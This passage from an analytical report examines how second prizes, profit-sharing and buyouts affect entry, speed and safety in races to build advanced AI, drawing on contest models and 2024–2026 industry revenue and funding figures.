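DARPA also changed how it paid for entry. In 2007 it gave 11 selected teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles. In the AI Cyber Challenge, it awarded $1 million each to seven small companies before the semi-final. Unlike a consolation prize, these payments help cover the cost of entry whatever the result. A small company that cannot borrow against a possible prize may need the money at the start.

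The $2 million awards to seven semi-finalists are closer to the equal prizes in Ghosh and Kleinberg's model. They totaled $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the top three places in the final. A team that expected to finish sixth or seventh still had $2 million to compete for. The finalists also had another year to improve their systems, so the payments could both reward past work and fund the next stage.

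Each contest took place once, with its own task, budget and public profile, and DARPA did not offer similar teams different sets of prizes. DARPA could test prize structures within a single contest by inviting comparable small companies and offering a randomly chosen half of them an extra payment for reaching a set standard. It could then compare how many from each half submitted a working system.

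## In models of the AI race, what does a second prize do to entry, speed and danger?

A town that runs a design competition wants its architects to work hard, but in a race to build advanced AI, hard work may add to the danger. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers fear that a developer in a hurry will neglect safety and cause a disaster that harms everyone. If they are right, a prize structure that makes each developer try less hard could help, unless it attracts so many extra developers that the race becomes more dangerous.

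Economists have studied this trade-off almost entirely with theoretical models. The answer depends on details such as what a developer must do to win the second prize.

### A race in which only one developer invests

Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, treat the race as a contest between firms that invest in research. Two of them had published a model of this kind in 2020. In it, a dominant AGI is worth 1. A developer that invests *x*, against a rival that invests *y*, builds the AGI with probability

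*ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*).

Here *a* is the highest chance of success that the developer's technology could give it, and *b* reflects how hard the research is. If *a* is 1 and *b* is zero, this is the lottery contest from earlier sections. Otherwise there is some chance that nobody succeeds.

The contestants in earlier sections wanted the largest expected gain. These developers want the best possible chance of winning, and their only financial constraint is that they must not expect to lose money. If a unit of investment costs *c*, a developer breaks even when its expected winnings, *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), equal its costs, *cx*. Dividing both by *x* and rearranging gives

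*x* + *y* = *a*/*c* − *b*.

The right-hand side is the developer's competition coefficient, the largest total investment by both developers at which this developer can still cover its costs.

Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.2 for both developers, while *a* is 0.5 for the leader and 0.3 for the weaker developer. The leader's coefficient is then 0.3 and the weaker developer's is 0.1. The weaker developer loses money once total investment passes 0.1, while the leader can continue without a loss until the total reaches 0.3. Because the leader wants the best chance of winning, it invests the full 0.3, and the weaker developer invests nothing. Likewise, with more developers, only the one with the highest coefficient invests, unless several tie for the highest.

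The 2020 article concludes from this that few teams would ever compete for AGI. As evidence, it cites American patent applications for machine learning, where Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead of everyone else. But the model allows fewer than three serious competitors unless there is an exact tie.

### A second prize for partial success

The 2020 model also includes a second prize, for an AI that is valuable but not dominant. The prize is worth α, between 0 and 1, and a developer achieves only this result with probability *dx*/(*b* + *x* + *y*). The developer's expected winnings become (*a* + α*d*)*x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), so the second prize has the same effect as an increase in *a*. The new coefficient is (*a* + α*d*)/*c* − *b*.

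Suppose the second prize in the example is worth 0.5, and *d* is 0.5 for the leader and 0.6 for the weaker developer, which is better at partial success than at complete success. The leader's coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.55 and the weaker developer's from 0.10 to 0.40. The weaker developer gains more but is still behind, so it still stays out. The leader now invests 0.55 instead of 0.30, and its chance of building the dominant AGI rises from 30% to 37%. Making the first prize 50% larger would have had the same effect on the leader.

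A second prize can also change which developer invests. If *a* were 0.3 for the first developer and 0.25 for the second, and *d* were 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, a second prize would raise the first developer's coefficient from 0.10 to 0.25 and the second's from 0.05 to 0.40. Only the second developer would then invest, instead of only the first. If both coefficients started below zero, so that neither developer invested, a second prize could start a race.

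The article's written conclusions about entry conflict with each other, and neither follows from the model, in which the number of active developers stays at one. The closing remarks list a second prize among the things that would bring more competitors into the race. The policy section recommends that governments offer prizes for intermediate results, partly because this might reduce the number of teams that could afford to take part. The conclusions about danger conflict in a similar way. The article says a second prize makes public control more urgent, because a dominant AGI becomes more likely, but it also lists a second prize among the policies for making the race safer. The model can't be used to decide between these claims, because its developers make no choice about safety. The 2024 chapter's summary repeats that a second prize "may be important" and reports no different result on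 entry.

### Why the weaker developer stays out

A developer wins this second prize by achieving the intermediate result, whatever its rank, so both developers could win it, or neither. A developer's chance of winning either prize depends on its share of total investment, so the leader's extra spending reduces its rival's chance of each. With ranked prizes, the leader can take only one and must leave the rest to others, which is why *m* equal prizes in an all-pay auction attract *m* + 1 contestants.

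Suppose the model instead gave the 0.5 to a developer that has invested something and whose rival builds the dominant AGI. The weaker developer could then invest almost nothing and still collect 0.5 whenever the leader succeeded. Since it only has to break even, it can spend that expected income on research. By an original calculation, the leader would invest 0.23 and the weaker developer 0.18.

Entry also depends on the leader's motives. The 2020 article considers a leader that maximises profit, so it stops investing when another unit would not increase its profit. Without a second prize, such a leader would invest about 0.12, just enough to keep out a rival with a coefficient of 0.10. With the prize for intermediate results, it would invest 0.19 on its own, far below the weaker developer's new coefficient of 0.40, so the weaker developer would enter. The article's prediction of more competitors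 is therefore correct in this example if the leader maximises profit and there is a second prize, but not with either change alone.

The table compares the cases, all calculated for the same two developers. The weaker one always wants the best chance of winning that it can afford.

| What the leader wants | Second prize | Leader invests | Weaker developer invests | Chance that someone builds the dominant AGI |
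|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of winning | None | 0.30 | 0 | 30% |
| Best chance of winning | For an intermediate result | 0.55 | 0 | 37% |
| Best chance of winning | For the runner-up | 0.23 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Highest profit | None | 0.12 | 0 | 18% |
| Highest profit | For an intermediate result | 0.12 | 0.28 | 24% |

A reward for partial success makes a dominant AGI more likely, whether or not the reward leads the weaker developer to enter. A reward for the runner-up raises total investment from 0.30 to 0.42 but makes a dominant AGI slightly less likely, because nearly half of the investment now comes from the developer with the worse technology. Both second prizes are added without reducing the first prize.

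### Developers who can cut corners

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger comes from competition between developers, because safety work slows them down. Each developer has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

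A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* measures how much the developer minds losing. When *e* is 0, it does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A second prize lowers *e*, as does anything else that makes losing more bearable.

The simplest version is one in which developers choose their safety levels before they know anybody's capability, even their own. Suppose *n* developers all choose *s*, and one of them considers a small cut in safety. If every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, a cut of 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. Against that, it wins in any case with probability 1/*n*, and its AI would then be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and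 the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

If this is more than 1, everyone chooses full safety. The table shows the probability of disaster with two and five developers when μ is 1. The second row is for developers who know their own capability but not their rivals'. The probabilities are original calculations from the model.

| What developers know | Two developers, *e* = 1 | Five developers, *e* = 1 | Two developers, *e* = 0.5 | Five developers, *e* = 0.5 |
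|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |

In every case, the danger rises with the number of developers and falls if they mind losing less. In the first row only the product *ne* matters, so a second prize that halves *e* but doubles the number of developers leaves the danger unchanged. In the second row the same change barely matters, as the chance of disaster is 67% with two developers at *e* = 1 and 68% with four at *e* = 0.5.

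Armstrong and colleagues find that extra developers are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill for winning. In the formula, a large μ means that capability usually decides the race, so a developer gains little by skimping on safety. With μ at 5, even five developers with *e* = 1 would choose full safety.

Developers in this model choose their safety level once, so they cannot react to falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players do react, by developing less safely. The researchers found this effect in unplanned, exploratory analyses. A second prize might lead a losing player to take fewer risks, but the experiment did not test this because it kept the incentive to beat the rival the same throughout.

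### Sharing the prize when others can join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms that agree in advance to share the winner's gains. It shows that when no firm is clearly ahead, an early agreement can in theory produce full safety and leave every firm better off on average. Firms gain the most from an agreement when the race is most dangerous.

The first row of the table shows how that is possible. If two developers have *e* = 1 and the winner has to give the loser a third of its gains, the winner keeps two-thirds. Losing is then worth half as much as winning, which is the same as *e* = 0.5, and both developers choose full safety. Each can expect half of the AI's value. When the winner kept everything, each could expect only a quarter, because a disaster destroyed the AI's value half of the time.

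That improvement might attract other developers. The next table adds an entry cost, expressed as a fraction of the AI's value. It assumes that developers who stay out get nothing and that losers split a third of the winner's gains equally. The figures are again original calculations.

| Entry cost | Winner keeps everything | Losers share a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 developers, 50% chance of disaster | 2 developers, 0% |
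| 0.12 | 2 developers, 50% | 3 developers, 56% |
| 0.09 | 3 developers, 67% | 3 developers, 56% |

When entry costs 0.20, no third developer joins and sharing removes the danger completely. At 0.12, sharing attracts a third developer and the race becomes slightly more dangerous. The newcomer is one more rival to beat, and it takes half the money that made losing bearable, so each loser gets only a quarter of what the winner keeps. At 0.09, the third developer competes even without sharing, and sharing again makes the race safer.

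Sharing is therefore most likely to backfire when another developer is close to entering. An organiser faces much less risk if it can limit entry or knows that the next developer is far from being able to compete.

### What one more month is worth

Developers can also make AI more dangerous by moving too fast for safety research to keep up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this kind of race, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Its safety effort is fixed, so it can reduce the danger only by slowing down to give safety research more time.

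A developer that delays by a month is certain to receive its rewards later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate *r*. It also becomes less likely to win the leader's share of total industry value, which Gan calls π. All *N* developers split the rest equally, as long as no catastrophe happens. The parameter κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 7.5% a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If developers are equally placed, the loss from a month's lower chance of winning is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

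In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely, but each developer is responsible for only one *N*th of the total hazard, so it counts only one *N*th of the reduction that everyone could achieve by slowing down together. Multiplying both sides by *N* shows that it accepts the delay only if a month saves more hazard than

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls this amount the hurdle. With three developers, *r* at 0.25% a month and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. If a common rule set the same pace for all three, they would count the whole hazard and none could gain a lead, so the hurdle would be only 0.25%. In Gan's baseline, the three racing developers use half their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%.

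Suppose the industry is worth 100. The leader wins a prize of 50, and each of the three developers, including the leader, gets 16.7 whatever happens in the race. Moving half of the prize into the equal shares cuts the prize to 25 and adds 8.3 to each share. That lowers π to 0.25 and the hurdle to 4.5%. Gan finds that the developers would then spend only about 8% of their computing power on research, and that the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

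### How much of the gain do new developers undo?

If two more developers join after this change, the hurdle for each of the five is 1.25% + 7.5%, or 8.75%, slightly higher than the 8.25% before the sharing began. This assumes that the industry is still worth 100, so the newcomers take equal shares of the same 75. If each newcomer instead adds 25 to the total, the leader's prize is a smaller part of the whole, so π falls to one-sixth and the hurdle to 6.25%. Under that assumption, it would take nine developers to bring the hurdle back to 8.25%.

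| Developers and prize | Part of the value that goes to the leader | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, original prize | 50% | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Three, half of it shared | 25% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| Five, each newcomer adds value | 17% | 6.25% | 11% to 25% | 53% to 66% |
| Five, same total value | 25% | 8.75% | 50% to 75% | 75% to 79% |
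| Three, all of it shared | 0% | 0.75% | 0.3% | 12% |

The ranges for five developers are this report's own estimates, based on what Gan reports for slightly higher and slightly lower hurdles. A newcomer does less harm when the leader stands to win less. In the last row, where the winner gets nothing extra, each new developer adds only 0.25% to the hurdle, so it would take 30 of them to bring it back to 8.25%.

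Gan takes the number of developers as given, so the model does not predict whether anyone would join. Adding an entry cost gives a rough idea. In the original race, three developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe and have an average share of 33, so each can expect about 8. A fourth would raise the probability to 81% and could expect about 5, so it would stay out if joining cost 6.

Sharing half of the leader's prize doubles what each of the three developers can expect, to about 17, because the industry is twice as likely to survive. A fourth developer could now expect between 8 and 12, so it joins, but a fifth would stay out because it could expect only 4 or 5. With four developers, the probability of catastrophe is between 53% and 66%, so the newcomer undoes only part of the improvement in safety. In the earlier example of developers who cut corners, one newcomer undid the entire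 improvement. The calculation here assumes a fixed total value and ignores discounting, which would change the amounts only slightly.

Gan also considers a different assumption about hazard. In the baseline, five developers working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than three, because the same hazard is divided between them. But each developer trains its own models, and another set of powerful models may well be another source of danger. If every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, each one counts the same fraction of the hazard it causes, however many rivals it has. The hurdle for developers in a race that started with three is then

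3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

In this version each developer may slow down as others join, because π falls. With the original prize, and each newcomer adding value, the hurdle is 8.25% for three developers and 7.5% for five. After half of the prize is shared, the hurdle is 4.5% and 3.75%. The total danger can still grow, because five developers are creating it instead of three. Gan finds that the total grows in every case calculated with the original prize, for one to five developers, but has no general proof.

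Sharing the prize could also make it harder for one developer to slow the race by setting an example. Gan finds that, near the equilibrium, rivals respond to one developer's restraint by slowing down only if the leader's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the amount each developer gets for certain, or more than three times for three developers. The original prize is exactly three times the guaranteed amount. After half of it is shared, the leader's prize equals the guaranteed amount, so rivals would speed up a little if one developer slowed down a little.

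All of these percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing developers use half of their computing power for research. An observer could infer only the product of κ and π from the speed of the race, not whether developers are racing for a large prize or for a smaller one that depends more heavily on being early. The value of sharing also depends on how dangerous speed is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25% rather than 75%, removing the leader's prize entirely would close 69% of the gap between the race and the common rule, instead of 91%.

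### When there is no safety in staying out

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. More competitors also increase the danger in Gan's model, but for partly different reasons, since each new developer there brings its own computing power.

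Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, beyond a critical number of firms, each firm would rather nobody built AGI, because the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, but they all keep racing. Dziuda explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

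The shared risk of disaster weakens the connection between prizes and entry. An architect who expects to lose a competition can stay out and earn money elsewhere. A developer that stays out of an AI race avoids the expense but would still suffer in a disaster, so staying out becomes a worse option as the race gets more dangerous. Some developers may therefore enter without any consolation prize, and taking one away would not necessarily persuade them to leave.

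The timing of a payment may also matter. In the same model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but beyond the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A developer can spend a grant on safety during the race, but it can't spend a second prize before winning it, unless it can borrow against the prize.

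The effect of entry also depends on who enters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some cases, even though it adds a competitor. As UChicago Harris describes it, the project would put safety ahead of speed and encourage private firms to be more careful too. A government that wanted a safer race could therefore try to attract cautious entrants in particular, which a prize open to everyone does not do.

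Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. The danger appears as soon as there are two, but additional ones make everybody less reckless. All competitors choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless competitor determines which levels are possible in equilibrium. An extra developer therefore does not have to make a race more dangerous, although most of these models suggest that it would.

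Competition can also leave too few firms in the market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can make firms release too early, but a firm can also wait and learn from what happens to its rivals. A firm that waits can therefore profit from coming second even without a prize. A prize for the second firm to release a system might bring in a firm that would never have released one, but it might also encourage a potential leader to wait.

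*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both earn profits continuously, even when one is behind. Each earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. Whenever the best AI is too advanced for current safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, so an income for second place is not enough to stop a race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms with equally advanced AI pause to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

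## Do AI developers who come second already get paid?

Models of the AI race must include a figure for the leader's share of the value. Gan assumed that the leader gets half and all developers share the rest equally. Company accounts, which now allow a rough check, show large incomes for more than one developer. But income is not always a prize for losing, and developers may have joined the race for other reasons.

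### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic, which makes Claude, earned the most of the developers in the table from July to September 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came second. The third row covers the AI business of SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI.

| Developer | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
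| OpenAI | About $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| SpaceX's AI business | $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out computing capacity | Company results |

Google and Meta also build advanced models, but their income from them is part of much larger businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic have swapped first and second place within a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's revenue has nearly tripled since that quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so it must have been about two and a half times Anthropic's at the time. The market is growing so fast that a developer can lose the lead and still earn far more than before.

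Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Without adjusting for this difference, the quarter's revenue splits 63–37. In Gan's model with two developers, that split would mean the leader gets about 26% of the value as a prize and the two share the rest equally. The prize would then be about half as large as Gan assumed.

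More recent figures are less reliable. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion a year at the end of October. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

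Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put OpenAI's figure at nearly $70 billion in late September, also citing unnamed sources. The lower number fits the quarterly results better. If revenue grew steadily through a quarter that brought in $10 billion, September's annualized sales would have been about $45 billion.

Coming second brings OpenAI a great deal of revenue, but not yet a profit. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Investors currently cover more than half of its costs. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million.

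### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest stay after GPT-4's was just over three months.

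This count is of models, so it can include a company's new model overtaking its old one. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since March 2023, although its scores don't match Epoch's September scores. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics but was behind in software engineering, so which model came first depended on the task.

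When the lead changes often, a developer in second place has a realistic hope of regaining it soon. This doesn't show that a newcomer could take the lead, because the same few established companies might be exchanging it.

Customers seem to respond quickly to new models. OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September. They then stalled, and the Wall Street Journal's sources largely blamed the disappointing GPT-6.2. Several developers, including the leader, can earn this income at once, so it is closer to the prize for partial success in Naudé and Dimitri's 2020 model than to a consolation prize. In that model, the prize for partial success did not necessarily attract more entrants.

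### Deals that hire the team and license its technology

Some developers have received money for giving up. In 2024, three large technology companies each hired the leaders of a smaller AI developer and paid to license its technology, but did not buy the developer itself. The sums below come from press reports, most of which relied on unnamed sources.

| Developer | Paid by | Reported sum | Who benefited | What the developer did next |
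|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Investors, who recovered their money with a modest profit | Stopped competing at the frontier and sold AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Investors, who roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in | Stopped pursuing general-purpose models and concentrated on office software |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Investors, founders and staff, who made large profits | Stopped training large models from scratch and built on open ones |

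Later deals of this kind involved companies that had never been at the frontier. In 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and to hire its leaders. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepared training data, and hired its chief executive.

These payments resemble a consolation prize because only a company that had built a strong team could receive one. They differ because nobody promised them in advance and the recipients stopped competing. An investor who expects such deals has more reason to back a new developer, even though each deal removes an independent competitor.

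Suppose an investment in a new AI developer pays back 20 times its cost if the developer succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor breaks even if the chance of success is 5%. If half of the failures instead ended in a deal that returned the original investment, the investor would break even at about 2.6%, so developers with about half the chance of success would be worth backing.

The people who leave may also keep competing elsewhere. Mustafa Suleyman, who had led Inflection, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and in 2025 announced a large model that his team had trained. Microsoft had until then relied mainly on OpenAI for its most advanced models, so Inflection's departure helped it become a developer itself.

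### Selling out, renting out and owning shares in the leader

xAI's owners received a different kind of payment. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) values at $1.25 trillion. That is the value of the whole combined company, including its rockets and satellites, so it says little about what investors thought xAI was worth on its own. SpaceX then raised $75 billion by listing its shares in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

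xAI has not left the frontier race, but its Grok models trail those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, as KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports. The revenue also includes sales from Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX acquired, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

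Unlike the losers in the contest models, a developer that owns data centres can recover some of its spending by renting them to the winners. This makes competing less risky, but it isn't a reward for competing, because a company that never trained an AI model could build data centres and collect the same rent. The rent also falls far short of what the developer spends. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the quarter, more than twice what its AI business earned.

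Some rivals also own part of the leader. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, develop their own models, hold large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, which Ehsan says came mostly from its Anthropic stake. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Google and Microsoft were among the investors in a separate $26 billion share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

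A developer that owns shares in its rival loses less by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lead it to take fewer risks with safety. But shares pay their owners whether or not those owners compete, so they also raise what a developer gets by not competing. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors who expect it to win can profit without funding a rival, which if anything weakens the case for backing a new developer.

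### State support

Governments support weaker developers for reasons other than profit, such as wanting AI that no foreign company can switch off. The French company Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The South Korean company Samsung led the round. The investors listed in Journal du Net's *Portée par Mistral AI, la French tech signe un mois de septembre* (2026) also include the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, but the list does not show how much of the money was public.

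Mistral is still in the race, but it may be aiming for a different prize. *Evropa si kupuje kontrolu*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes how the company moved from trying to rival OpenAI and Anthropic to offering a European platform for AI that customers control themselves. Being the best in Europe may be enough for a government that wants a domestic supplier. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a management job in Tel Aviv similarly mattered far more to one candidate than to the others.

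Other governments have paid for computing power. In 2024 Canada offered the developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards it. In 2025 South Korea went further and announced a national contest to develop Korean models, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at regular intervals. The teams receive support during the contest, so the scheme lowers the cost of taking part as well as rewarding the winners. It is the clearest case of public money drawing companies into building large models, but the teams are competing to lead in South Korea, which is much easier than leading the world.

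### Did these payments bring in new developers?

New developers have kept appearing since the 2024 deals. The table lists some of the best funded, with the amounts announced or reported by the date shown. Some may have raised more since.

| Developer | Founded | Funding | Reason the founders gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | To build safe superintelligence without pressure to sell products first |
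| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2 billion in October 2025 | To give the United States an open alternative to Chinese models |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | To make advanced AI easier to understand and adapt |
| AMI Labs | Around the end of 2025 | About $1 billion in March 2026 | To develop AI that models the physical world, instead of relying on language |

None of these reasons involves a payment for coming second. This is weak evidence, because founders who are asking for billions of dollars have good reason not to discuss failure, and investors might count on a buyout without saying so. A more informative case is from 2025, when, according to press reports, Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused. Meta then hired another co-founder, Daniel Gross. Sutskever evidently wanted something else more than a guaranteed payout,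 although the offer may have reassured his investors.

The dates also count against the simple explanation that these payments drew developers in. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Mistral and xAI started before Microsoft made the first of the three deals, and Reflection AI started at about the same time. Many developers therefore entered before there was any recent example of a large payment for giving up. Later founders knew about the deals, but they also knew that ChatGPT had been a huge success and that investors were eager to fund AI.

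That eagerness could explain why new developers enter, even without a consolation prize. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026), and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing in November. The analyst Lukas Muehlbauer told The Korea Times that some demand for Anthropic's shares may come from investors afraid of missing out. When capital is this plentiful, people with strong reputations can raise money even if their chance of success is small.

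Entrants may also hope to come first. In December 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its revenue might well overtake OpenAI's within a year, and it did (Fortune, 2026). Less than a year after he spoke, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, nearly 11 times as much, though early investors gained somewhat less because the company had issued new shares. Investors who saw this could reasonably conclude that the big reward comes from overtaking the leader, and look for the next company that might do it.

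Catching up may also have become cheaper. Mistral trained its latest large model in two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Newstream's *Evropská AI se dere vzhůru. Mistral novým modelem dotahuje čínskou špičku*. Assuming each processor cost $4 an hour, that training run would have cost about $23 million, excluding salaries, data, earlier experiments and failed attempts. The model still trails the strongest ones in some areas, such as programming. Newcomers can also build on models with openly available weights instead of starting from nothing. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best such model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

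But staying at the frontier has become far more expensive. Anthropic spent $14.4 billion more on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, a rise of 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of almost $19 billion, although some of it paid for serving customers rather than training. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* states that five large cloud companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Many newcomers therefore have to rent it from companies that build competing models.

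Several companies gave cost as their reason for leaving. When Adept made its deal with Amazon, it said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models. Character.AI's interim chief executive said the same year that frontier models had become too expensive for a start-up to train. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope in the field, moved away from competing on large general-purpose models in 2024, and the Chinese company 01.AI stopped training the very largest models soon afterwards. If generous payments for losing had been widely available, some of these companies might have stayed longer, or they might have sold sooner.

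All of these influences changed at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from the number of new developers which of them mattered. A better test would use a sudden change in only one. For example, if regulators in one country blocked deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, researchers could compare investment in new developers there and in similar countries that still allowed such deals. If investors had been counting on buyouts, funding should fall in the first country, with the largest drop for developers that have little chance of coming first.

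### Could a later prize still go to one winner?

Some people expect the real prize to come later, when AI does most of the research needed to improve AI. They think the first developer to reach that point could improve its models faster than anyone could copy them, until its rivals had nothing that customers wanted. If so, today's revenue is what developers earn during the contest, and it is almost no evidence of how the final prize will be divided.

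AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and rivals can use AI in the same way. So far no developer has turned this help into a lasting lead, but a decisive advantage might appear only once AI can do nearly all of the research, including choosing what to study.

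Market valuations don't settle the question either, because a high price for the company in second place may reflect what it would earn by staying second or its chance of coming first. Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, and OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. These values would be reasonable if investors expected both companies to go on sharing the market. They would be just as reasonable if investors expected one of the two to take everything, with a 62% chance that it would be Anthropic and a 38% chance that it would be OpenAI.

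If there is a decisive prize, some of the payments that losing developers now receive may disappear just before anyone wins it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid for the teams at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI because skilled researchers were scarce. A company whose AI could do the research would have little reason to pay billions for a losing team. Data centres would probably keep their value for longer, since the winner would still need computing power. A developer that expects a decisive prize should therefore count on a buyout only if it can sell while rivals still need its staff.

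A single winner would be more likely if developers stayed at the top of Epoch's index for longer and the gap between first and second grew. It would also be more likely if the leading developer kept its best model for its own research instead of selling access to it, giving up revenue now for a larger advantage later.

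## Would promises to share AI's benefits draw more developers in?

Some researchers and governments want something broader than the buyouts of 2024. They want a commitment, made before anyone wins the race, that the winner will share its gains. Such a promise could draw developers in or keep them out, depending mostly on whom it pays and what they must do to qualify.

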